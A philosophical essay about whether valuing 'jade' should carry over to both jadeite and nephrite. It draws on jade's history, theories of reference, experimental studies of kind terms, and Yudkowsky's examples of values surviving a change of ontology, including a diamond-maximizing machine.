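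According to the Penn Museum, Asian carvings began to reach Europe by the middle of the seventeenth century, when Mesoamerican jade was extremely rare and nearly forgotten, and Europeans transferred the name to the carvings. So Europeans used the word for jadeite first and nephrite later, whereas in China jadeite was the later arrival.

In 1846 the French chemist Alexis Damour published an analysis of white "oriental jade" from a piece carved in India. He found its composition was closest to tremolite, a mineral in the amphibole group. After French and British troops sacked the Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860, bright green jade began to arrive in Paris. Damour wanted to know whether it differed from the white kind only in colour. In 1863 he reported that it was a separate mineral and named it jadeite.

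He also placed jadeite in the wrong mineral family, and in 1865 he repeated a Chinese merchant's claim that it came from a mountain in Zhejiang, although China has no known jadeite deposits. But he did record the merchant's name for it, *fy-tse* (*feicui* in modern spelling). In his 1863 paper, he wrote that the green jade was already more sought after than the white and that even the smallest pieces had considerable commercial value, so his analysis can't have caused the difference in demand.

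### Did Chinese buyers notice the difference?

Hilary Putnam brought jade into philosophy in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), an essay on how words for substances get their reference. He says briefly that "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, whose quite different chemical structures produce the same texture, and that "the Chinese do not recognize a difference". On this telling, people had long valued what seemed to be one stone when chemists discovered that it was two, as happens to the collector.

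LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), disputes the history. He argues that Chinese speakers had applied their word for jade, *yù*, to nephrite for millennia before jadeite arrived from Burma. They noticed the difference and came to accept jadeite as *yù* anyway. He thinks their earlier use of the word had left open whether such a stone would count, so they were neither correcting a mistake nor making one.

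Most of the evidence favours LaPorte. Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, says that the Chinese understood the Burmese material to be different from Hetian jade and named the vivid green variety feicui, after the kingfisher's feathers. The separate name suggests that they did see a difference. Yù still covers both stones, as Putnam could reply, but it also covers agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli. Liu and colleagues compare yù to the English word "pearl", which people use for freshwater and saltwater pearls without supposing that they are the same.

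Ji Yun, a scholar and official at Qianlong's court whom LaPorte cites, wrote in the 1790s about how prices had changed during his life. He recalled that in his youth people didn't regard feicui from Yunnan as jade, and gave it the name only grudgingly. Yunnan was the province through which the Burmese stone reached China. Fifty or sixty years later, people treasured feicui, and it cost far more than "true jade". This is one man's memory, and he moved among people who could afford such things. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody recognized a difference. It also means that some jadeite was reaching China well before 1784.

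Hacking (2007), in *The contingencies of ambiguity*, explains that nephrite got its name from a medical belief about a different mineral, the jadeite of Mesoamerica. The Spanish called that stone "kidney stone", which became *lapis nephriticus* in Latin. In 1758 the Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt turned the Latin into "Nephrit". The name entered German through a 1780 translation of his work, and Werner included it in his classic system of minerals in 1791. Hacking thinks mineralogists probably had samples of nephrite by then, but he isn't certain.

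Sources disagree about Damour's part in this. Liu and colleagues say that he named the amphibole stone nephrite because he assumed it was the same as chalchihuitl. But in the passages they reproduce from his 1846 paper, he suggests classifying the stone as "compact tremolite", and Hacking and the Penn Museum both date the mineral name to the eighteenth century. He seems to have kept an existing name. Either way, the names would be a poor guide to what to value, because if the accidents had gone differently, Europeans might now use "jade" for the green stone alone.

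Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, is dissatisfied with all the existing accounts, including LaPorte's. Philosophers call a class a *natural kind* when its members share a nature that explains their common properties, as gold does. Longy argues that "jade" had every feature of a word for a natural kind until the 1860s. She also argues that it has not since become a mere label for stones with a certain look and feel, even though it now applies to two chemical kinds without distinction. If it had, speakers would automatically count any new material that looked and felt right as jade, but she thinks they would hesitate. She concludes that jade is still a natural kind, but a common one rather than a scientific one.

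Hughes's article contains a small real-world version of Longy's thought experiment. In April 2012, he and two colleagues bought white pebbles and a carving at a Guangzhou jade market, and the low prices made them suspicious. Of seven pieces they photographed after testing, three were nephrite and four were an unusual glass. Nobody proposed calling the glass a third kind of jade. That fits Longy's view, but only weakly, because the glass was manmade and sold under a false description.

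Longy also argues that the category is useful in inference and explanation. Although Kim claims that jade isn't projectible, the two seem to be right about different properties. Kim's example was colour, but a carver who has found jade difficult to chip can expect the next piece to be difficult too, whichever mineral it is.

### What people prized in the stone

Chinese writers left unusually explicit statements of why they valued jade. The dictionary-maker Xu Shen listed five virtues of the stone. In the translation Barnes uses, its lustre stood for charity, its sound for wisdom, its hardness for courage, its smoothness for equity and its translucence for rectitude. (Barnes places him in the second century BC, but his dictionary dates from around 100 AD.) Barnes adds that jade objects symbolised rank, power, wealth and immortality. Xu Shen can only have had nephrite and the older yù stones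 in mind, so we can ask how well jadeite meets a standard written for other stones. The comparison below draws on Barnes, Hughes, and Liu and colleagues.

| What people prized | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Toughness | The tougher of the two | Tough, but less so |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |
| Texture | Silky, from matted fibres | Blocky, from larger interlocking crystals |
| Lustre | Waxy | Almost glassy in fine pieces |
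| Most expensive colour | White | Emerald green |
| Rarity | The commoner true jade | The rarer |
| Ritual use in ancient China | Thousands of years | None |

Jadeite is hard and translucent, polishes well, and has to be ground by carvers, as nephrite does. But it differs from nephrite in feel and luster, and it had no part in the ancient rituals. Hughes reports that some traditionalists still hold its short history against it. Someone who wanted a hard, translucent stone for intricate carving could use either, but a person looking for the substance that Zhou kings gave their nobles would have no reason to accept jadeite.

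Prehistoric Europeans' use of jade shows how completely a value can depend on the reason for it. They made tools from both jadeite and nephrite, presumably because tough stone makes good tools. According to Liu and colleagues, they stopped using jade once they had metals, and eventually forgot that it existed. Jade was still as tough as before, but they no longer needed it for tools.

### Prices and names today

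Three years after Damour named jadeite, the American geologist Raphael Pumpelly wrote that feicui was perhaps the stone the Chinese prized most. Fine jadeite was still the most prized jade in 2012, according to Hughes, but nephrite had been catching up. Barnes reports that mutton-fat nephrite sold for US$3,000 an ounce in 2010, more than gold, and Hughes wrote two years later that white Hetian nephrite was fetching nearly as much as jadeite.

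These reports don't give a single price for either mineral, and there probably isn't one. River pebbles from Hetian cost much more than nephrite from nearby quarries, partly because quarried stone may have hidden cracks and carvers like the rusty skin pebbles acquire in the river. Some dealers therefore fake the skin. Buyers seem to have a separate standard for each stone. Hughes says the most expensive nephrite is white, as do Liu and colleagues. If so, Hughes can't be quite right that most Chinese enthusiasts judge all jade by the emerald green of the best jadeite.

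China's national standard for gem names, GB/T 16552, lists feicui and nephrite separately. It also allows "Hetian jade" as a name for nephrite wherever it was mined, and Barnes notes that people tend to use the name for any white mutton-fat nephrite. Some white nephrite from the Sayan Mountains of Siberia, which China began importing in 2005, now sells for as much as the local stone. Buyers have again accepted something new under an old name, this time because it is the same kind of rock and looks the same.

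Hong Kong trade regulations have since 2009 defined *fei cui* as rock made wholly or mainly of jadeite, omphacite or kosmochlor, three related minerals. Liu and colleagues want gemmologists everywhere to use this term instead of "jadeite", because jadeite is a mineral while the gem is a rock that may contain several minerals. The publisher's page for the first edition of Lotus Gemology's *Broken Bangle* (2024) adds that mineralogists had recognized the problem by the 1930s. Barnes makes a similar point but prefers the geological term *jadeitite*. The argument about rocks and minerals is sound, though the book's sponsors include a fei cui dealer and the Gemmological Association of Hong Kong, which Liu chairs and which promotes a fei cui standard.

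So even the collector's list of subclasses depends on who is classifying. A mineralogist could divide her green stones into jadeite and omphacite, while a Hong Kong dealer would sell both as fei cui. The union rule starts from a given list, but the choice between these two classifications doesn't depend only on chemistry.

Law has sometimes treated the two stones differently for reasons unrelated to beauty. In 2008 the United States banned imports of jadeite and rubies from Burma, but not nephrite, to cut off income to the country's military government. Congress was not concerned with whether both stones deserved the name "jade", and a ban on everything called jade would have harmed nephrite miners in British Columbia, who had nothing to do with the Burmese government.

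### Did jadeite inherit its value or earn it?

Jadeite seems to have become valuable in China largely because of its colour, translucence and rarity, rather than because it shared a name with nephrite. In Ji Yun's account, it cost far more than nephrite by the 1790s, yet he still reserved the phrase "true jade" for nephrite. This suggests that jadeite's price rose before people fully accepted it as jade. Agate and turquoise are also called yù, but they don't have the standing of either stone. The Olmecs and the early Japanese had treasured jadeite without any help from nephrite's reputation.

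China's existing jade tradition probably helped jadeite gain prestige. Burmese jadeite arrived in a country with skilled jade carvers, wealthy collectors and an emperor who, according to Liu and colleagues, was obsessed with jade. A bright green stone might have gained prestige more slowly somewhere with no tradition of revering hard, translucent carvings. Jadeite may well have owed some of its prestige to nephrite, but we can't tell how much from the surviving evidence.

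The later history looks more like divergence. Buyers came to want white nephrite and green jadeite, and the stones' relative prices moved with fashion. Prices are only a rough measure of what people value, since they also depend on supply. A family might pay more for a jadeite bangle and still feel more reverence for an old nephrite carving. But if both stones had kept one common value, we wouldn't expect separate standards of quality, or expect jadeite to go from barely accepted to more expensive than nephrite within one man's lifetime.

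The real history of jade is therefore a less tidy example of a concept split than the collector's cabinet. Damour's discovery of the split was news to European mineralogists who had supposed that all oriental jade was one substance. For Chinese buyers, the important event had come decades earlier, when a new stone arrived and they gradually accepted it under an old name. They could see that it was different and had time to decide what they thought of it. The collector, who has been treating both minerals as one, has to decide whether her past enjoyment of "jade" was enjoyment of both. The eighteenth-century buyers never faced that question about jadeite because they had judged it separately from the start.

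## Does the meaning of the word decide which subclasses keep the value?

The collector may hope to avoid the question about her past enjoyment. She has always said that she values jade, so perhaps she only needs to find out what "jade" referred to when she said it. The argument goes like this:

1. She values jade.
2. The word "jade" has always referred to a definite class of stones, even when nobody could say what they had in common.
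3. So she has always valued the stones in that class, whether she knew it or not.
4. So every stone in the class keeps its value, and a stone outside it never had any.

If the class includes both jadeite and nephrite, the union rule follows. In the 1970s Putnam and Saul Kripke persuaded many philosophers of something like the second step. But their theory gives no single answer when the original samples were of two kinds, and the third step is doubtful even for words that refer to only one kind.

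### How samples fix what a word covers

Kripke and Putnam argued against the view that a word like "tiger" applies to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind, such as a striped animal with four legs. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, recount Kripke's objection that if tigers had only appeared to be striped and four-legged, the description would be false of them, but "tiger" would still refer to them.

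Putnam's own argument, in *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973), uses an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that people can't tell from water in ordinary conditions. The liquid isn't H2O, and he abbreviates its long chemical formula to XYZ. In 1750, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they each called "water". Putnam holds that their words still referred to different liquids, because they used them for different stuff.

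On this account, speakers attach a word to samples, and the word then covers whatever is of the same kind as the samples. Scientists may need centuries to find out what that includes. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, adds that later speakers inherit the word through a causal chain and needn't know what the shared nature is. If jade were like gold, the collector could ask a mineralogist what her word had referred to for the past thirty years.

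Putnam allows for samples that don't match. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" presupposes that it contains the same liquid as most of what people have called water. If it holds gin, the speaker doesn't intend the definition to stand, and some "fallback" condition replaces it. Putnam also compares new cases with the *normal* samples, so a rare local liquid with a different structure isn't water even if it passes every everyday test. In a passage from his 1975 essay, quoted in Martí's *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, he writes that if samples of water had had nothing deep in common, having enough of the superficial characteristics would have made something water.

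If we apply these provisions to jade, the answer depends on the mixture:

| Stones people learned the word from | What "jade" covers |
|---|---|
| All nephrite | Nephrite only |
| Nearly all nephrite, a few jadeite | Nephrite only, and the few were never jade |
| Nephrite and jadeite in equal numbers | Any stone with enough of the familiar surface features |

If the meaning of the word decided which subclasses have the value, then in the second row only the typical subclass would have it, which is one of the union rule's rivals. In the third row, both minerals would have it, but so would any imitation that looked and felt right. Putnam doesn't say how rare a variety has to be before it stops counting as normal, so there's no clear line between the two rows.

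"The same kind" is vague too. *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann, 2021) mentions the *qua problem*, which is that any sample belongs to many kinds and pointing at it doesn't select one. A nephrite bowl is a sample of nephrite, amphibole, silicate and rock. Jadeite is also a silicate and a rock. So whether the collector's two bowls are of the same kind depends on how finely we divide kinds, and she had no opinion about that when she learned the word.

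Wikforss, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?*, discusses words such as "jade", "sugar", "air" and "sand", which speakers took to name natural kinds but whose samples have no common microstructure. If the speakers' intentions make "jade" a natural-kind word, then it failed to refer to anything, and everything people said about jade lacked content. Wikforss finds this unacceptable for words as central to our lives as "air". Many philosophers have concluded instead that whether a word is a natural-kind word depends on the world, not on what speakers believed, so "jade" never was one.

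The collector should reject the first option because it implies that she spent thirty years valuing nothing. That is about as implausible as the claim that there was never any warmth for Yudkowsky's warmth-loving species to value. The second option lets her word refer to something but doesn't determine what it refers to.

### What did the old word refer to?

Hartry Field suggests an answer in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), using Newton's word "mass" as his example. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed, while rest mass is the same at every speed. Field proposes that Newton's word *partially* referred to each of them. On his account, a sentence containing such a word is true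 if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

This works well for jade. "Jade is a silicate" is true because it holds for both minerals. "Jade is a compound of sodium" is true of jadeite and false of nephrite, so it is neither true nor false. Suppose the collector has said "jade is worth more to me than quartz", and quartz is worth 2 to her. If both minerals are worth 10, her sentence is true. If nephrite is worth 11 and jadeite is worth 1, it is neither true nor false, although these values satisfy the averaging condition for a stock that is 90% nephrite. If we insisted that her old sentence was true, both minerals would have to be worth more than quartz, but we would be assuming much of what she wants to find out. She needs the two values before she can use Field's rule to tell whether the sentence is true, so the rule can't supply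 them.

LaPorte extends his view of the Chinese word *yù* to other words for kinds, and thinks that speakers often settle later what old usage left open. Koslicki lists him alongside Field among those who have used partial reference to explain how words survive changes of theory. LaPorte's main chemical example is heavy water, or deuterium oxide. Harold Urey and his colleagues reported deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron in its nucleus, in 1932. LaPorte argues that "water" had been vague, and that chemists then made it more precise by including deuterium oxide, rather than *discovering* that it was a kind of water. To show that they could have excluded it, he imagines a planet whose ocean consists of deuterium oxide, which people there call "dwater" and don't count as water.

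Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, replies that chemists weren't free to choose. They had come to classify elements by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, and deuterium has the same atomic number as ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium oxide also makes up such a tiny part of natural water that nobody on Earth had a standard sample of it to name separately. Her deeper objection is that "dwater" isn't projectible, so it can't support inferences from some samples to others. She compares it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial predicates, the best known of which is "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" helps us predict the color of the next one. Massimi argues that LaPorte can save "dwater" from this problem only by assuming that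 deuterium oxide content fixes what the word refers to, which is the kind of assumption Putnam makes and LaPorte had set out to reject.

Hendry argues in *Elements, Compounds and Other Chemical Kinds* (2006) that names such as "hydrogen" had determinate extensions all along, because chemists intended them for substances that survive chemical change and can be components of other substances. Nuclear charge turned out to be what these intentions had picked out, so if chemists know this now, they must have discovered it.

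Massimi makes a good case that chemists had strong reasons for their choice by the 1930s, but it's less clear that the word's meaning was already settled in 1750. She concedes that isotopic varieties could conceivably be treated as different substances, and that given the present periodic table it "just happens" that chemists don't normally do so. She also notes that deuterium oxide would be a separate substance on Needham's (2000) approach, which classifies substances by their thermodynamic behaviour. The headline of Scientific American's June 1935 article *Heavy Water* could support either side, since it called the substance "A New Water" but emphasised how distinctly its properties differed from those of plain water.

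Neither reply does much to settle the meaning of "jade". Ordinary and heavy water consist of the same two elements in the same proportions, but jadeite and nephrite don't have even that in common. Massimi's argument is about chemical words, and she thinks LaPorte's is stronger for biological ones because biologists have rival schools of classification. Jade is similar, since mineralogists and Hong Kong dealers divide the stones differently. So LaPorte may well be right that usage left the matter open and people decided it later.

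If he is right, the collector's argument has a serious problem. Suppose the people who made that decision had excluded jadeite. Each stone would have looked and felt the same, and she would have enjoyed it just as much for thirty years. It would be strange if their choice about a word had made half the stones in her cabinet worthless to her.

### What people do with kind words in experiments

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to Twin Earth. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested other people's. They recruited 600 participants online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each read about a liquid, a metal or an animal whose hidden structure differed from that of water, gold or tigers. For some participants it had all the familiar surface features, and for others it had none of them. They then chose between three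 statements: it is water, it is not water, or there is a sense in which it is water and a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". When the surface features matched, they answered as follows:

| Look-alike | Member in one sense only | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the surface features didn't match, between 69% and 81% said the thing was simply not a member. So appearance made a large difference, and in all three cases only a minority gave the verdict that many philosophers had thought obvious.

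Some people might choose the two-sense option just to hedge. A second experiment reduces that worry because its 182 participants rated the two senses separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the look-alike matched on the surface, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that there's a sense in which it is a member and 4.39 for the claim that there's a sense in which it truly isn't. Both averages are significantly above the midpoint of 4, though the second is only slightly above it. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people probably have two separate standards for membership, one based on hidden structure and one on surface features.

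They also mention earlier work pointing the same way, including *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), in which Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that words for kinds can refer in more than one way. In a 1994 study by Malt, participants judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, but presumably only the salt water counts as water. People therefore can't be using H2O content alone to decide what counts as water.

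It is less clear why people use one standard or the other. In another experiment, Tobia and colleagues found that participants relied more on hidden structure in a scientific setting. Devitt and Porter, whose results Martí reports, found no such effect in a 2023 study. They described a synthetic seed with the look, taste and nutritional content of rice but completely different genes. In one version, a lab assistant takes a bag of it to a restaurant, where the chef serves it as rice. In another, the assistant takes it to a botany class. Most participants didn't count the seed as rice in the restaurant version, but a substantial minority did, and that minority was larger in the botany version. Participants relied more on hidden structure for "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", a plant name with no practical use for most people. Devitt and Porter therefore think the standard depends on whether people have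 a practical interest in the thing.

Devitt and Porter's 2021 study on biological kind words raises a doubt about all such results. Participants who had to choose between a statement based on hidden structure and one based on description split almost evenly. But when they saw only one of the statements, most accepted it, whichever it was. Devitt and Porter take this to show that individuals use both standards. It could also mean that people tend to agree with any reasonable statement they are shown.

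Koch and Wiegmann's two preregistered experiments come closest to the jade case. Each had 200 native English speakers, who first practised judging whether a statement was true at the time it was made. In one experiment, people from Earth arrive on Twin Earth in the eighteenth century. One of them, Mary, sees a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. In one version, the settlers then drink, cook with and bathe in the liquid for forty years, calling it water. In the other, they fall asleep on arrival and wake forty years later. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement. The second experiment has the same structure, with "salt" in place of "water".

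| Participants who called the statement true | On arrival | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Water, settlers used the word daily | 16% | 40% |
| Water, settlers slept | 13% | 11% |
| Salt, settlers used the word daily | 19% | 53% |
| Salt, settlers slept | 12% | 16% |

Long use of an old word for a new substance therefore led many participants to judge that the word applied to it, though for water they were still a minority. This resembles the arrival of jadeite in China, except that Chinese buyers could see the difference and the settlers can't. The settlers learned their word from one liquid and eventually applied it to two, whereas in the collector's case people learned the word from stones that were mixed from the start. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on words learned from a mixture.

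### From the word to the value

These experiments measure how people apply words and categories. To support the union rule, the collector must also infer what she values from what the word covers, and some of the same stories show how unreliable that inference is.

When Mary first sees the pond, at least 80% of Koch and Wiegmann's participants think she is wrong to call the liquid in it water. But if she is thirsty, that liquid is what she wants. The settlers go on to use it for everything they used water for on Earth, and nothing in the story suggests that they are worse off. Here the word "water" covers only one of the two liquids, but someone who wants to drink and wash has the same reason to value both.

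Heavy water shows the opposite mismatch. "Water" covers both ordinary and heavy water on the usual classification, but an engineer who needs heavy water for a reactor can't use tap water instead. A handbook that Massimi quotes says that producers must process at least 8,000 units of ordinary feed for every unit of heavy water, an expense that would be pointless if ordinary water were just as useful to the buyers.

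Martí makes a similar point about the synthetic rice. Suppose you are having lunch with a friend who is severely allergic to most foods but can safely eat rice. Even if you were willing to call the new seed "rice", you wouldn't order it for her until someone had tested it. Some of Devitt and Porter's participants seem to have had related worries. They thought the question was whether the chef had behaved properly, so the experimenters had to add an instruction to leave that aside.

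The philosopher Amie Thomasson, whom Martí quotes, has a child with a dangerous allergy to tree nuts. A parent who went by the word "nut" would needlessly ban doughnuts and nutmeg, but would let the child eat cashews, pistachios and almonds, which can cause a reaction. The parent needs the class of foods that cause the reaction, and can find it only by asking why the child was avoiding nuts.

Martí mainly wants to show that calling two things by one name doesn't make them the same kind of thing. She often asks her students, "If we called birds 'pigs', would pigs fly?" About 80% say yes at first, then realize that pigs would still need wings. In the same way, the collector can't give nephrite the qualities she loved in jadeite by calling both jade.

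Martí is less concerned about jade itself. She thinks it may not matter in everyday life that the two stones share a word, since both are mainly ornamental. That is probably true for someone buying a cheap pendant, but it's less convincing for serious buyers, who judge each stone by its own standard and may find one a better ornament than the other.

### Valuing the name, the nature or the stone

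The third step of the collector's argument doesn't distinguish between different things she might mean by "I value jade". She might value whatever people call jade, or she might value these particular stones for some property they have. We can tell which by imagining that everyone agrees tomorrow to stop calling nephrite "jade". If she would still want her nephrite bowls, she didn't value them for being called jade.

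Most people who love a stone don't value it for its name, but some do. A dealer may need stones that a laboratory will certify as jade because his customers pay for the certificate, and he would lose money if the definition changed. The union rule is correct for him as long as the market calls both minerals jade and prices them the same. A collector who wants an example of everything called jade also has to follow the dictionary.

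A person may value a hidden nature that she can't identify. Putnam remarks that most people want their wedding ring to be real gold, not just to look like it, though few could test it. They rely on experts for both the meaning of the word and the thing they want. This may be why only 6% of Tobia and colleagues' participants called the look-alike metal simply gold, although the experiment didn't ask about value. For such a person, the value does follow what the word refers to, because she wants whatever shares the nature of the standard samples.

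If the collector valued jade in this way, the theory of reference would describe her value correctly but wouldn't determine what she should do. The samples have two natures, so "the nature of these stones" doesn't pick out one thing for her to want. She could want each nature for its own sake, or decide that neither is good enough. Semantics can't settle which, just as it couldn't settle which mineral was the normal one in an evenly mixed cabinet.

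### What reference can settle

The meaning of the word matters when people have to act on what someone said. Suppose the collector dies and her will leaves "all my jade" to her niece. The executor has to decide which objects the phrase covers. He can hand over the jadeite and the nephrite and keep back the green glass without needing to know which stones she loved. If the cabinet contains a piece of omphacite, he may have to consult a gemologist or a court.

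What the word covers is also a sensible place for the collector to start while she is alive. When she said that jade had given her thirty years of pleasure, she was talking about the stones in her cabinet, and a mineralogist can tell her which were jadeite and which were nephrite. Both minerals are therefore candidates for the old value, while quartz she never took for jade is not. But she may also care about other stones, because one that nobody calls jade could have the quality she was after, just as the pond on Twin Earth had what Mary wanted.

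The niece may want to sell some of the bowls and keep the ones her aunt cared about most. She can't learn which those are from the will, however carefully the executor reads the word "jade". She would do better to ask people who knew her aunt which bowls her aunt took out to show them, and what she said she liked about them.

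## When does valuing every subclass preserve what mattered?

If nobody who knew the aunt can say what she liked about her bowls, the niece has no reason to favour either mineral, and she might as well go on treating both as her aunt did. Yudkowsky gives the best argument for keeping a value by default in his article about the species that values warmth. His argument works well when a valued thing turns out to be made of something unfamiliar. But when it turns out to be two things, we also need to know whether both have whatever made the original valuable.

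### The case for keeping the value by default

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky compares his rule to "saving the phenomena", the principle that a new scientific theory must still reproduce everyday observations. Heliocentric astronomy, for example, has to explain why the Sun appears to rise and set. Similarly, a new theory about what things are made of should by default leave our values unchanged. Someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still do so after learning physics.

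He describes how easily the species could get this wrong. Its members picture a crowd of vibrating particles, feel no warmth, and conclude that the universe contains none. He explains that their emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is a basic quality, and not to the pictures they learn from physics. So the missing feeling is no evidence that the water isn't warm. Similarly, a collector who feels nothing when she reads that jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium hasn't discovered that she never cared about jadeite, since few people feel anything when they read a chemical formula.

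Yudkowsky also separates the fact that heat consists of disordered kinetic energy from the claim "There is really no such thing as heat." He reads the claim as advice to stop having warm feelings about a universe like ours, although it sounds like another fact. The advice follows from the physics only if we also assume that nothing but basic, indivisible heat can be valuable. He sees no reason to assume this, because nobody had a right to expect the lowest level of the universe to match our built-in picture of it.

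This is convincing for warmth because everything the species called warm turned out to be the same underlying thing, so the species can only transfer the value to that thing or give it up. His harder case, in which the species had lumped the heat of chili peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, is closer to jade. By default the species goes on valuing each kind of heat, but he allows that "some non-default line of reasoning" might change how it feels about peppers or fires.

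He doesn't say what that reasoning would be, but a detail of his story suggests one possibility. The species wants the outside world to be warm, not just to feel warm itself, as we want our friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. A fire heats a room even when nobody is in it, but a pepper only seems hot to whoever eats it. So this species should probably stop valuing peppers as warm things, even though the default is to keep valuing them. A species that cared only about the sensation could keep valuing both fires and peppers, as long as the two sensations were alike.

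### When both kinds have the ground

The two species agree about the physics, but their values have different grounds. This suggests that the union rule preserves what mattered when the ground of the value is present in every subclass. The rule gives every subclass the same value, so each must also have that ground to the same degree, or close enough that the valuer doesn't mind the difference.

A prehistoric toolmaker wants an axe that won't shatter. Nephrite is tougher than jadeite, but if both are tough enough for the job, the union rule gives the right answer. If a tougher axe is always better because it lasts longer, he should value nephrite somewhat more, and the rule is only approximately right.

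Looks are harder to judge because the answer depends on how we describe them. Both minerals qualify if the collector wants beautiful stones, but glassy green jadeite doesn't if she wants the waxy lustre of white nephrite. We could make almost any two things share a ground by describing it vaguely enough (a jade bowl and a sunset are both beautiful), so she needs a way to tell which description is accurate. She could imagine that a visitor broke one of her nephrite bowls and replaced it with an equally fine jadeite one. If she wouldn't feel that she had lost anything, the broad description is probably right.

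The condition fails for someone who values jade because of its place in ancient Chinese ritual, since only nephrite had that place. It also fails for someone who reveres jade as the stone of the Olmecs, since theirs was jadeite. The union rule would have each of them also value a mineral that lacks the history they care about.

People often value a thing for several reasons at once. Suppose the collector's 10 for jade was made up of 6 for its beauty and 4 for its part in Chinese ritual, which she took to be true of all jade. Nephrite is then worth 10 and jadeite only 6. If 90% of the dealer's stock is nephrite, a new piece of jade is worth on average:

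$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$$

This violates the averaging condition, which would require 10. But the violation is justified here, because she set her old value of 10 when she thought jadeite had a history that it didn't have.

The shared-ground condition makes the union rule redundant for someone who knows why she values something. If she knows that she values jade for its beauty, she can look for beautiful stones and ignore the list of subclasses. But people often can't say why they value something, and then they need evidence that every subclass has the ground, whatever it is. The collector's past reactions are one source of evidence, since equal enjoyment of both minerals suggests that both have whatever pleased her.

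How things came to be included in a category is also evidence of whether every subclass has the quality people valued. Chinese buyers came to accept jadeite as jade after years of handling it, and presumably wouldn't have if it had been soft and dull. When people admit things to a category because of a quality they value, each subclass is likely to have that quality, but we can't expect this when they admit things for another reason, such as passing a test that is easy to carry out.

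### Does a carbon-14 diamond count?

Sometimes a valuer has no further reason behind its value. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example is appealing because the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Carbon is then a basic type of object in the machine's ontology, labelled 6, and the machine's utility function counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. The machine then finds evidence that atoms have parts.

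The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as nuclei with exactly six protons and go on making diamonds. In Yudkowsky's account, a machine that could only consider universes made of indivisible atoms would explain the new evidence by supposing that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, was simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. This is a more elaborate version of the case of the species that gives up on warmth, and it is a good reason to want some default.

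But the redefinition raises the question of whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same kinds of bonds as an ordinary carbon-12 atom, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. The machine's old utility function didn't distinguish among carbon atoms, so the union rule gives diamonds of either isotope full value, as de Blanc's map would. Yudkowsky thinks we can't guess what the machine would treat as relevant without knowing more about it.

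To apply the shared-ground condition, we need to know why diamond was valued. If the designers wanted it for its crystal structure, both kinds of carbon will do. If they wanted something that lasts, carbon-14 is a poor choice, because half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. If the machine wants diamond for its own sake, nothing supports the value except the old definition. That definition counted every carbon atom, so counting both kinds preserves the whole value. The union rule is therefore strongest for values that have no deeper reason behind them, which are probably rarer among people than among hypothetical machines.

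### Chimpanzees and the word "person"

Yudkowsky compares the machine's question to asking whether a chimpanzee is truly a person, by which he means whether we should care a lot about chimpanzees, not how we should use the word. People are used to valuing whole human minds. They then learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of these parts. He describes a chimpanzee as able to feel empathy and work out how to reach a goal, but with a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language (language in which phrases can contain phrases of the same sort).

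If everyone agrees about these facts and someone then redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the new definition will either include chimpanzees or exclude them. Whoever writes it is therefore deciding how much chimpanzees matter, even if the redefinition looks like a technical clarification.

Yudkowsky calls the question about chimpanzees exactly analogous to the one about carbon-14, which seems too strong. A chemist who knew nothing about neutrons would already have counted carbon-14 as carbon because it reacts in the same way, but people had not already agreed to count chimpanzees as persons. The union rule extends a value only to subclasses of the old concept, so it covers carbon-14 but can't settle the case of chimpanzees, where the dispute is about whether they belong to the concept at all.

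Someone can get almost any result from the rule by choosing the list of subclasses. If persons are beings that can plan and feel empathy, chimpanzees are a subclass and the rule gives them the full value of a person, but if persons must also have recursive language, the rule gives chimpanzees nothing. Both definitions fit nearly every adult human, so past usage is little help in choosing between them.

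The shared-ground condition doesn't settle the dispute either, but it clarifies what the dispute is about. Some people think persons matter because they can suffer, and others think they matter because they can reason in language. Their disagreement is ethical, and measuring the frontal cortex more precisely won't resolve it.

### Kim and Fodor on jade and pain

Once a valuer has decided which property grounds the value, she still has to find out which subclasses have it. Kim's argument that jade isn't projectible suggests that she needs separate evidence for each. He supports it by showing how easy evidence would be to get if jade were projectible.

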